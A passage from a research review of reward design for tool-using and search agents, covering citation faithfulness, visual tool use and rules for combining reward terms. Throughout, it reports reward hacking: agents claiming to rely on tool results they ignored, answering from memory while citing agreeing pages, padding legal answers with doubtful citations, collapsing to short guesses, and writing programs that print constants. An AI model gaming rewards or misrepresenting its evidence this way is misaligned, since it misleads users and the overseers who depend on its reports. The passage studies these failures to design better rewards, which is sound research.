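| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training agents to answer correctly did not make their citations more faithful. The only statistically clear difference from the base model was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would have detected a change of about 7 points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents had also learned to answer by searching but could not search during the test.

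Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that some of the citations that moved in their test may reflect obedience to the prompt, and they did not check a sample by hand. In one case, the base model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a page about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. But the cartoon page then contained those words, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the test during training, with a penalty when a citation follows the added phrase, but they did not train an agent this way.

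### Proof-of-Use and tool-call hacking

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make an agent's dependence on tool results part of its reward. They define tool-call hacking as earning a high reward through well-formed tool calls and correct answers without basing reasoning or actions on those results. They limit the term to retrieval tools, because mistakes with a calculator or a code interpreter are easier to see.

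In an example from the Proof-of-Use paper, a tool's results were replaced with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and correctness, wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The paper describes this contrast as consistent across questions, but it gives only one example and no rate.

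They also treat reliance on a few tools as a symptom. When they retrained DeepResearcher with more tools, it made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the web browser. This is weaker evidence, because an agent can rely on one tool and still use everything it returns.

In Proof-of-Use, every document has an identifier. After each tool result, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and list the identifiers of the documents it relied on. The reward is the average of three terms:

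- The citation reward gives a step +1 if the agent's markers are well formed, the list matches the verdict and every identifier belongs to a document that the tool returned. Otherwise the step scores −1. A "helpful" verdict needs at least one identifier and an "unhelpful" verdict needs none. The term is the average over steps, or 0 if the agent used no tools.
- The altered-evidence reward tests one randomly chosen step with a valid citation. If the agent found the result helpful, the software replaces the cited documents with text on another topic and rewards the fall in the probability of a "helpful" verdict. If the agent found the result unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model and rewards the rise in that probability.
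- The answer reward is α × support + (1 − α) × correctness. A judge model scores support by comparing the answer with the cited evidence, and correctness by comparing it with the reference answer.

The weight α falls as the agent improves:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

Here c is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight α changes. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, α is 0.95 when average correctness is 0.2 and 0.05 when it is 0.8. The agent therefore earns this term mainly by giving answers that its citations support early in training, and mainly by giving correct answers later. The other two terms keep their full weight throughout.

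### Whether valid identifiers prove use

The citation reward measures none of the three kinds of faithfulness. An agent would earn the full reward at every step by calling every result helpful and listing the first identifier, or by calling every result unhelpful and listing nothing. The support score does measure support, but an agent that answered from memory can earn it by citing a page that agrees with its answer.

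Only the altered-evidence reward tests whether the agent relies on the documents, and it does so only for the verdict, not for the answer. An agent could learn to judge accurately whether a passage is on topic and still answer from memory. The inserted passages may also be false, so part of this term rewards the agent for trusting invented text.

Because the three terms are simply averaged, an agent can also earn reward from the easy ones without answering correctly. The table shows the reward for five attempts late in training, when α is close to 0. "Responsive" means the probability of the agent's verdict changes by 0.7 when the evidence changes.

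| Attempt | Citation | Altered evidence | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory, no tool call | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, valid citation, unresponsive verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, valid citation, responsive verdict | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Correct, valid citation, unresponsive verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correct, valid citation, responsive verdict | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |

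A wrong answer with good citation habits can earn a higher reward than a correct answer from memory. The behaviour in the fourth row also fits Ma, Huang and colleagues' definition of tool-call hacking, and it earns the second-highest reward.

The trained agent answered well. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model by their average scores on seven question-answering tests. A language model judged accuracy, and F1 measures overlap with the reference answer.

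| Agent | F1 | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, original tools | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| DeepResearcher, same tools as Proof-of-Use | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| Proof-of-Use, before reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use | 57.2 | 67.4 |

The agent also handled unfamiliar tools better. On BioASQ, a test of biomedical questions, it scored 45.6 against 38.9 for DeepResearcher, and its lead grew when Ma, Huang and colleagues added an irrelevant tool. The training curves suggest that the support term mattered, because training without it was unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed, equal mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final level than with the shifting mix.

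These results show better answers, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use was first trained on example attempts written by GPT-5, so the rewards are not the only difference from DeepResearcher. Its lead is also smaller on F1 than on judged accuracy, which is the kind of score it was trained to raise. A count of how often its answers changed when the evidence changed would directly measure how much they depend on the evidence, but Ma, Huang and colleagues did not publish one.

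### Consistency between reasoning, evidence and answer

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, concentrate on what the agent writes between searches. Their method, VERITAS, uses three checks:

- Think–search: each query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- Information–think: the reasoning after a search uses the results and agrees with them.
- Think–answer: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

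These checks come closer to transparency than anything else in these rewards, but they measure consistency. An agent could choose an answer from memory and still write reasoning that agrees with the documents and leads to that answer. None of the checks changes the evidence to see whether the answer changes, so none tests whether the answer depends on the evidence.

Existing agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, Search-R1 answered 43.3 per cent of questions correctly and the search agent DeSA answered 42.4 per cent. But Search-R1 passed the information–think check 56 per cent of the time, and DeSA passed it 16 per cent.

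A version of Search-R1 trained with an additional reward for correct format was just as accurate, at 43.6 per cent, but passed only 24 per cent of the time. It often made its next query without discussing the results of the last one, and kept searching until the search limit forced it to answer. Its last piece of reasoning contained the answer in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent without the format reward. The format reward, which was easy to earn, had damaged the reasoning without lowering accuracy, the score that most developers watch.

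A large judge model is too slow and expensive to check every step during training. Xu, Wu and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples for the information–think check, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of them to imitate its verdicts. The smaller judge agreed with Claude on 90 per cent of the rest. On 100 examples that one of the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with the human 91 per cent of the time and Claude 85 per cent.

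They then added the new terms to Search-R1's exact-match reward, with weights of 0.05 for information–think and 0.02 for think–answer. They left out think–search because agents already did well on it. In the standard version, the agent trains on correctness alone for the first pass through the data, and then the weights on the faithfulness terms rise gradually to their full values. The table gives averages over seven tests, in per cent.

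| Training | Exact match | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Correctness and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Correctness and information–think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Correctness and both faithfulness terms | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The gain in accuracy is small, but accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points across three repeat runs of the information–think version. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret. Training against a judge can teach an agent to produce what the judge scores highly instead of what the judge is meant to detect, a risk that Wang, Tian and colleagues describe for AI judges in general. Xu, Wu and colleagues used the same distilled judge to reward the agent and to score it afterwards, so some of the improvement on the information–think check could come from this effect.

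The think–answer column provides a partial safeguard. It comes from a simple text match, and it rose by 6 points even for the agent trained only on information–think, which had no direct incentive to raise it.

### Whether early faithfulness training was hacking

When Xu and colleagues applied the information–think reward from the start of training, the agent passed the check 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent when they introduced it gradually. But its exact-match score was lower, at 43.3 per cent compared with 44.7. They call this reward hacking, and suggest that the early reward stopped the agent from exploring different strategies.

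Their numbers do not establish that. The agent was no less accurate than Search-R1, at 43.1 per cent, and much more consistent. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the tests, it passed the check 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for the agent trained gradually, and was slightly more accurate. A designer who cares about faithfulness might prefer it. It would count as hacking if the extra faithfulness were only apparent, which a test with an independent judge or altered documents could check. They did find that giving the faithfulness reward a weight above 0.05 lowered accuracy.

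### A reward for looking like a lawyer

Citations are even easier to exploit when nothing checks them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that ignored correctness. It counted citations (weight 1), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), each relative to the untrained model's average. They designed the reward to be bad, so the experiment shows how such a reward fails but not how often developers use one. The table gives results on 320 test questions.

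| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of answers in the required form | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the answer was in that form | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The prompt required the model to end with a line stating its answer, yes or no, but the trained model usually omitted it. The missing lines account for the whole fall in accuracy. The model may or may not still have been able to reason about law. It gave only about 35 usable answers, so its true accuracy when it did give one could plausibly lie anywhere between 49 and 79 per cent. On a separate set of 84 questions, it gave five usable answers, one of which was right.

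Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations for the missing answers. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, since the reward does not penalise responses without one. Or the answers may have been cut off, because the software stopped every response at 256 tokens while the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, leaving little room for a final answer.

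The second explanation is more likely, although Sahoo and Shenk support the first with a proof. The proof assumes that a response can be equally long and contain as many citations with or without an answer. In that case, including the answer line doesn't lower the reward, so the model has no incentive to drop it. The line lowers the reward only when it competes with other text for limited space. Both explanations involve reward hacking. Running the trained model with a higher token limit would help to distinguish them, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this to future work.

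They suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit. A small reward for correctness would not make short answers competitive, because a bare "yes" scored about −1.1 on their reward and the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0. A correct answer would have to be worth more than about 2 points.

The citations were of doubtful value. In the 84-question set, the trained model's responses contained 12 case names, all of which passed an automatic check of their form. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, and another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Sahoo and Shenk did not look the names up in a case database, and their software shortened some of them, so they cannot say how many the model invented. The identifier check in Proof-of-Use is stronger because it guarantees that the document exists, but it does not test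 the document's content either.

### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Right answers with wrong evidence are easier to spot when an agent crops and enlarges images, because a researcher can see whether a crop contains the object in question. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent that cropped the wrong region, misdescribed it, and still answered correctly.

To measure how common this is, they tested two agents on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large images. For each correct answer, they asked GPT-4o whether any of the agent's crops contained any object the question asked about. This lenient test was passed by 57 per cent of correct answers from DeepEyes and 43 per cent from Pixel-Reasoner. They think the agents often guessed from clues in the text, such as the answer options.

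Hou, Xu and colleagues blame unfaithful tool use on rewards that depend mainly on the final answer, or on whether the agent called a tool at all. *FaithEyes* (2026) also blames bonuses for any tool call that accompanies a correct answer. Hou, Xu and colleagues' reward adds a score for each tool result to the score for the answer. A judge model decides whether the result provides useful evidence. It sees only the question and the result, such as a cropped image, so the agent's reasoning and code can't sway it. The trained model used its tools much more faithfully on V\* with no loss of accuracy.

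This reward ensures that the agent has useful evidence, but not that its answer depends on that evidence. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence in six models by replacing every crop with one from a random part of the same image. DeepEyes scored 83.3 per cent on V\* with its real crops, 83.8 per cent with random ones and 83.3 per cent with no tool, so even its good crops made no measurable difference to its accuracy on this benchmark.

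Other models depended heavily on their crops. Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8 to 23.6 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.1 to 30.4. Accuracy fell partly because models detected the mismatch and kept requesting new crops until they reached the limit, as Mini-o3 did in 85 per cent of cases. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

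Wang, Peng and colleagues suggest that training on outcomes alone causes the failures, but the comparison does not establish this because the six models differ in many other ways. It does show that a reader cannot assume that a crop explains the answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) also makes the point that a visible crop shows where an answer came from only if the model used it.

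### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

In these experiments, moderate faithfulness rewards did not lower accuracy overall. VERITAS and Proof-of-Use raised average accuracy, and Hou, Xu and colleagues' reward left it unchanged on V\*. One would expect this when the documents are good, because an agent that reads them carefully will usually answer better.

Accuracy and faithfulness conflict when the documents are wrong or incomplete. An agent that relies on a misleading page will give a wrong answer, while one that ignores the page may answer correctly from memory. When the documents don't contain the answer, a faithful agent should say so, but exact-match scoring gives that response zero. Khan and Bhuyan told their four models to reply "I don't know" in such cases, and the models did so on 15 to 52 per cent of questions, depending on the model and dataset. A reward for correctness alone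 would train this behaviour away because a guess is sometimes right, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with missing documents.

Faithfulness scores can also make answers less helpful, even when the facts are not in dispute. An agent can raise its support score by claiming less, as Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisers did. This matters more for long reports than for answers of a few words.

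Reward designs differ in how they protect accuracy. *OneSearch-VL* (2026) trains an agent to research questions about images and videos. Its reward combines correctness and query quality with two judged scores, one for whether the evidence establishes each required fact and one for whether the agent identified the right things in the image. The agent gets none of this combined reward if the format is invalid, but a well-researched wrong answer can still earn some.

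*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) instead uses a threshold to keep noisy scores for visual evidence and reasoning from pulling the agent away from the correct answer. It also discards training examples with correct answers but poor visual evidence. The paper supports its design with a proof that combining several complementary scores leads towards nearly Pareto-optimal policies, which can hardly improve on one aim without losing on another. It interprets this as improving evidence and reasoning without losing accuracy. Pareto optimality alone does not guarantee that, because a policy with excellent evidence and mediocre answers can also be Pareto-optimal. The threshold and the weights therefore have to protect accuracy.

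## Experiments that compare ways of combining rewards

Several groups have trained the same model on the same reward terms and changed only the rule for combining them, so their comparisons show how much of a failure comes from that rule. Most of these experiments use mathematics or coding problems, and only a few involve agents that call tools.

### The rules, applied to the same answers

Each rule changes some part of the weighted sum, R = Σ wᵢrᵢ.

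- Per-term normalisation puts every term on a common scale before adding them. The advantage of response j is Aⱼ = Σ wᵢ(rᵢⱼ − mean of term i) / (standard deviation of term i), where the mean and standard deviation come from the response's own group. MO-GRPO and GDPO both work this way. GDPO then normalises the results again across the whole batch of questions, so that advantages don't grow as the designer adds terms.
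- Adaptive weights change during training, depending on how well the model is doing on each term. DRBO and AMRP are examples.
- A constraint gives the auxiliary term a target. The reward is R_P + νR_A, and the software raises ν while the average of R_A is below the target and lowers it once the average is above.
- The minimum, R = min(R_P, R_A), gives a response the lower of its two scores.
- Gating pays the auxiliary term only when the response has earned the primary one. In Li and colleagues' version, trust-anchored gating or TAG, R = R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ).

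The table shows the advantages these rules give to answers in two groups of four. The first group contains one answer of each kind. In the second, all four answers are wrong and only one is short. The normalised rows leave out GDPO's batch step. Adaptive weights and constraints have no separate rows because at any one step they are weighted sums.

| Rule | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Short answer when all are wrong |
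|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.73 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | +1.10 | +0.88 | −0.88 | −1.10 | +1.73 |
| Normalised, equal weights | +2.00 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | +1.73 |
| Normalised, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | +1.00 | +0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 | +0.17 |
| Minimum | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Gate, λ = 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

Only the gate favours both correct answers in the first group and gives the short wrong answer nothing in the second. The minimum scores a long correct answer no higher than a wrong one. Normalising each term keeps a small weight small in the all-wrong group, because the weight multiplies the score after the division and so does not cancel.

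### Normalising each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA compared GDPO, which they developed, with GRPO on tool calling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 examples, with separate reward terms for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, GDPO scored higher on both. A version of GRPO that did not divide by the standard deviation matched GDPO on correctness but did not converge on format. On mathematics, with a reward term for length, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. GDPO's accuracy on the AIME competition was up to 6.3 per cent higher than GRPO's with one small model and up to 2.3 per cent higher with another.

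Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that normalising each term preserves distinctions that the sum destroys. That is true when one response in a pair earns neither term, because the other then gets twice the advantage for earning both terms as for earning one. But one of their examples is wrong. Suppose two of three responses earn only the first term and the third earns only the second. All three sums are 1, so GRPO gives every response zero advantage. The paper says GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights it doesn't, because the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on one term and the opposite on the other, so they cancel. With unequal weights the advantages are non-zero. If the terms are correctness and brevity, this is a group of long correct answers and short wrong ones, where the designer most needs the algorithm to choose between them.

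Designers also do not always want every reward term to contribute equally. *MO-GRPO* (2025) aims to make the terms contribute evenly without manual tuning, and reports better results than GRPO on a simple decision problem, machine translation and instruction following. Translation quality has several aspects that one translation can satisfy together. In Li and colleagues' mathematical model, MO-GRPO protects the primary term only if one response can satisfy both terms often enough. This has to be possible in more than about 18 per cent of cases when the primary action succeeds nine times in ten, and in more than 49 per cent when it succeeds eight times in ten.

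Liu, Dong and colleagues also consider normalisation insufficient. They found that when one term is much easier than the others, the model often maximises it whatever the weights. They therefore used a gate that counts the easy term only if the hard term has reached a set threshold, and they report that this improved the prioritised term more than a larger weight did. *GDPO* is already used for search agents, for example in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

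### Weights that follow the scores

Adaptive methods keep the sum but move weight between the terms. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, shift weight towards the weaker scores. Yuan and colleagues tested this version and another that favours whichever terms have improved most recently. Their own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP, September 2026), uses three signals for each term:

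- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(m̄ − mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the term's running average and m̄ is the mean of those averages.
- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/mᵢ, where σᵢ is the term's standard deviation.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ), where Δᵢ is the latest change in the running average.

Softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), which is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. Each weight is proportional to the product SᵢVᵢPᵢ, and the weights always average 1. A term therefore gains weight when it lags behind the others, varies a lot or stops improving.

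Yuan and colleagues developed AMRP after seeing a run with fixed weights collapse into short wrong answers. At the end of that collapse, training accuracy averaged 0.09, and format and length averaged about 0.94 each. If the averages stayed there, AMRP would give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two terms about 0.06 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length would then receive a reward of 0.13, and a correct answer that failed both would receive 2.87, so the method would be close to training on accuracy alone.

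The standard deviation of a yes-or-no term depends only on its average, so σᵢ/mᵢ is high whenever the average is low, and the volatility signal V adds little information beyond S.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, 83 problems from the AMC competition and 30 from AIME 2024. The table gives averages over the three tests for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a scale of 0 to 100.

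| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, favouring recent gains | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only method that left the model more accurate than before training, but on the mean of all three criteria it came last among the trained models, behind even fixed weights. If format and length split the weight not given to accuracy, AMRP beats fixed weights when accuracy has more than about 51% of the total weight, and beats the better version of DRBO when accuracy has more than about 73%. Most people who ask a mathematics question would put accuracy above both thresholds. AMRP's lower format and length scores still matter, because they mean that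 many answers ran into the 3,000-token limit before they were complete.

The evidence that fixed weights did harm is firmer than the evidence that AMRP improved on the untrained model. On MATH-500, fixed weights lowered accuracy from 86.4 to 72.0 per cent, a loss of 72 problems, while AMRP left it at 86.6. AMRP's gains over the untrained model came from AMC and AIME, and amount to about seven problems on the first and two on the second. (Yuan and colleagues copied each of these problems 32 times, but generated the answers without random sampling, so the copies add little information.)

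The harm also depended on the model. Fixed weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent, and AMRP raised it to 18.6.

The results also depended on the training algorithm. With fixed weights, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.5 per cent under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, which does not compare answers within a group. This supports the view that GRPO's normalisation causes much of the damage, although all three figures are below the untrained model's. With AMRP, the averages rose to 60.7 under GRPO, 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO. Yuan and colleagues describe AMRP and GDPO as complementary, but AMRP did worse with GDPO than with GRPO.

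With fixed weights, giving accuracy twice the weight of each other term raised average accuracy under GRPO only from 37.5 to 45.9. Yuan and colleagues did not test a larger fixed weight or publish a run with accuracy as the only term. The missing accuracy-only run matters more, because AMRP's weights can come so close to accuracy alone that the comparison can't show whether the auxiliary terms helped. Each result also comes from a single run. When they varied AMRP's settings, average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7, and two settings ended slightly below the untrained model.

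### Correct answers and good citations

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages and cite them. One reward term measured correctness, and the other measured whether the cited passages supported the answer (faithfulness in the sense of support). The table gives averages over the ASQA and ELI5 datasets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, correctness | Qwen3-4B, citations | Llama-3.1-8B, correctness | Llama-3.1-8B, citations |
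|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.1 | 48.4 | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| Fixed equal weights | 38.4 | 63.7 | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 40.0 | 75.2 | 53.1 | 79.1 |
| DRBO, favouring recent gains | 42.8 | 46.9 | 42.4 | 53.3 |
| AMRP | 43.7 | 74.6 | 65.7 | 85.4 |

Here AMRP did not sacrifice one criterion for the other. With fixed weights, the averages obscure a failure on ELI5, which requires long explanations. Llama's citation score on ELI5 rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the passages identified Rob Davies as the answer, and the model cited the right document but fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him.

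AMRP raised Llama's correctness on ELI5 to 65.3, three times the untrained score, but Qwen's only from 22.2 to 23.5. Such a large difference between the models is suspicious. A language model measures correctness on ELI5 by checking whether the answer implies a list of reference claims, and training also used the same kind of score as the reward. Llama may have learned to write better explanations or just text that the checker accepts, and human readers could tell which.

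The rule for combining rewards matters less when the rewards measure similar things. Yuan and colleagues trained on a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Fixed weights raised Qwen's average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP reached 79.5.

### Fixed weights that did not fail

Lu, Wang and colleagues (*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Under GRPO with fixed weights, accuracy was about 0.83 whether its reward had a half, a third or a quarter of the weight. These figures average over the best checkpoints, not just the final model, but answers still averaged 650 to 701 tokens, far from a collapse. The model is larger than most of those that failed and solved most of the problems, so few groups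 of sampled answers would have contained only wrong ones.

One of their two adaptive methods multiplies every reward in a training step by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier model could match. Under standard GRPO this should change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. The accuracy of GRPO runs with the method differed from that of runs without it by between −0.007 and +0.018, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. Under algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, the factor changes only the size of the training step, not the relative weights of the rewards.

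### Nine rules on the same problems

Li and colleagues made the widest comparison. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, and tested them on 1,498 others. The reward always combined correctness with a second term. In one set of runs, the second term was 1 for any answer under 200 tokens. In another, it was 1 for any negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in an automatic checker. Only about 5 per cent of the correct answers are negative, so this term almost never agrees with correctness.

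The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. The first three columns of results come from the brevity runs and the last two from the negative-answer runs.

| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 4B, average tokens | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
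| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 9 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the reward included the brevity term, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to write a nine-token guess under every rule except TAG. These guesses were still right more often than the untrained model's answers, probably because the token limit cut off most of the untrained model's working. The trained model therefore looked like an improvement over the untrained one, and only a comparison with the run trained on correctness alone showed how much accuracy was lost by adding the brevity term.

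The constraint failed. It aimed for half of all answers to be short, and ν started at 0.5. Once nearly every answer was short, ν fell to zero in about 20 steps, and the rest of the run trained on correctness alone. Accuracy did not recover, presumably because almost every attempt was by then a bare guess, which left no worked solutions to reinforce. This is not a fair test of Moskovitz and colleagues' method, which lets a weight become negative and so pushes back against an excessive score, whereas Li and colleagues' version stops at zero. Li and colleagues also constrained brevity, while a designer worried about accuracy could constrain accuracy instead. *SAW* (2026) describes a related design, Safe RLHF, which uses constrained optimisation to balance helpfulness against safety.

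The minimum also collapsed, even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer, because it gives none for a long correct one either. Correct answers to these problems were usually longer than 200 tokens, so the easiest way to earn any reward was to guess briefly and sometimes be right. TAG differs from the minimum only in giving half the reward for a long correct answer, and this change raised the result from 0.219 to 0.581.

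A penalty for moving away from the original model did not help either. At a penalty weight of 0.01 the equal sum still collapsed, and at a weight of 1 the model hardly learned anything. Leaving out the auxiliary term for a random half of the groups also did not help, except in the larger model's negative-answer run.

### Smaller weights and later collapses

Li and colleagues tested whether a small enough auxiliary weight prevents the failure by repeating the negative-answer experiment on the smaller model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5. In every run, nearly all the answers became negative and single-attempt accuracy fell to 0.02–0.03, compared with 0.31 for TAG and for correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. Li and colleagues did not test weights below 0.1.

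For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked almost perfectly in the negative-answer runs, where pass@4 was 0.616, but failed in the brevity runs. A developer who had tuned the weights on one model or one auxiliary term would have had no warning that they might fail with another.

Accuracy can also collapse late in a run, after a long stable period. Li and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a longer token limit. In the negative-answer run, accuracy under the equal sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 0.044, against 0.708 for correctness alone. With a brevity term, answers under the equal sum shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early on. Their length then recovered but kept oscillating, and accuracy ended at 0.579. TAG's accuracy ended at 0.711 in the negative-answer run and 0.663 in the brevity run.

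### What the gate cost

Compared with correctness-only training, TAG shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's answers by 44 per cent (from 310 tokens to 175) but lowered its pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. It shortened the smaller model's answers by 33 per cent and lowered its pass@4 from 0.481 to 0.453. Li and colleagues estimate the noise in these scores at about 0.02, so the larger model's drop is probably not just noise.

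Short answers may explain the smaller model's loss of accuracy. Under TAG, 55 per cent of its answers were shorter than 200 tokens, compared with 11 per cent under correctness-only training, and about 70 per cent of those short answers were wrong. The gate never rewards a short wrong answer, but the model seems to have learned to answer briefly on questions where this was rewarded and then done the same on questions where it was not. Tuning λ did not remove the loss. Across values from 0.25 to 4, accuracy on single attempts stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, below the 0.310 of correctness-only training.

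TAG lost more accuracy on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With a brevity threshold of 128 tokens, its accuracy was 0.657 and 0.627, against 0.766 for both models when they trained on correctness alone. The constraint also kept accuracy above 0.6 on both, so TAG had little or no advantage over it here. In the negative-answer runs, however, TAG matched correctness-only training on both models, and every other rule collapsed.

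TAG also worked with three reward terms. The gate becomes R_P(1 + ΣλₖRₖ)/(1 + Σλₖ), with one λ for each auxiliary term. When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, an equally weighted sum gave the 4-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 0.018, and almost all its answers were short and negative. TAG reached 0.452, compared with 0.503 when only correctness was rewarded.

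### Programs that finish quickly

The same failure appeared when the auxiliary term rewarded speed. Li and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models to write programs, using one reward term for passing all the tests and another for finishing within 60 milliseconds. The table gives pass@4 on 185 held-out problems and the average running time in milliseconds.

| Rule | 1.7B, pass@4 | 1.7B, time | 4B, pass@4 | 4B, time |
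|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.176 | 137 | 0.459 | 383 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 | 0.593 | 486 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 12 | 0.350 | 63 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 24 | 0.372 | 49 |
| TAG | 0.355 | 307 | 0.595 | 434 |

The equal sum made the programs much faster mainly by making them wrong. In one example, the smaller model's program printed a constant without reading its input. TAG kept accuracy level with correctness-only training, and the small differences between the two mean little with only 185 problems.

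Average running time includes wrong programs as well as right ones, so the share of programs that are both correct and faster than a human reference solution is a better measure of what a designer wants. For the larger model, that share was 0.164 with correctness alone, 0.201 with the sum, 0.208 with MO-GRPO and 0.215 with TAG. The sum and MO-GRPO almost matched TAG by this measure, and the correct programs they lost were ones that ran slowly. For the smaller model, the share was 0.099 with TAG and 0.103 with correctness alone, so the speed term did not help.

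In a harsher version, the speed term required a program to finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When the rewards were summed, 98 per cent of the smaller model's programs exited immediately and none was correct. TAG kept pass@4 at 0.335.

### Whether a length threshold prevents collapse

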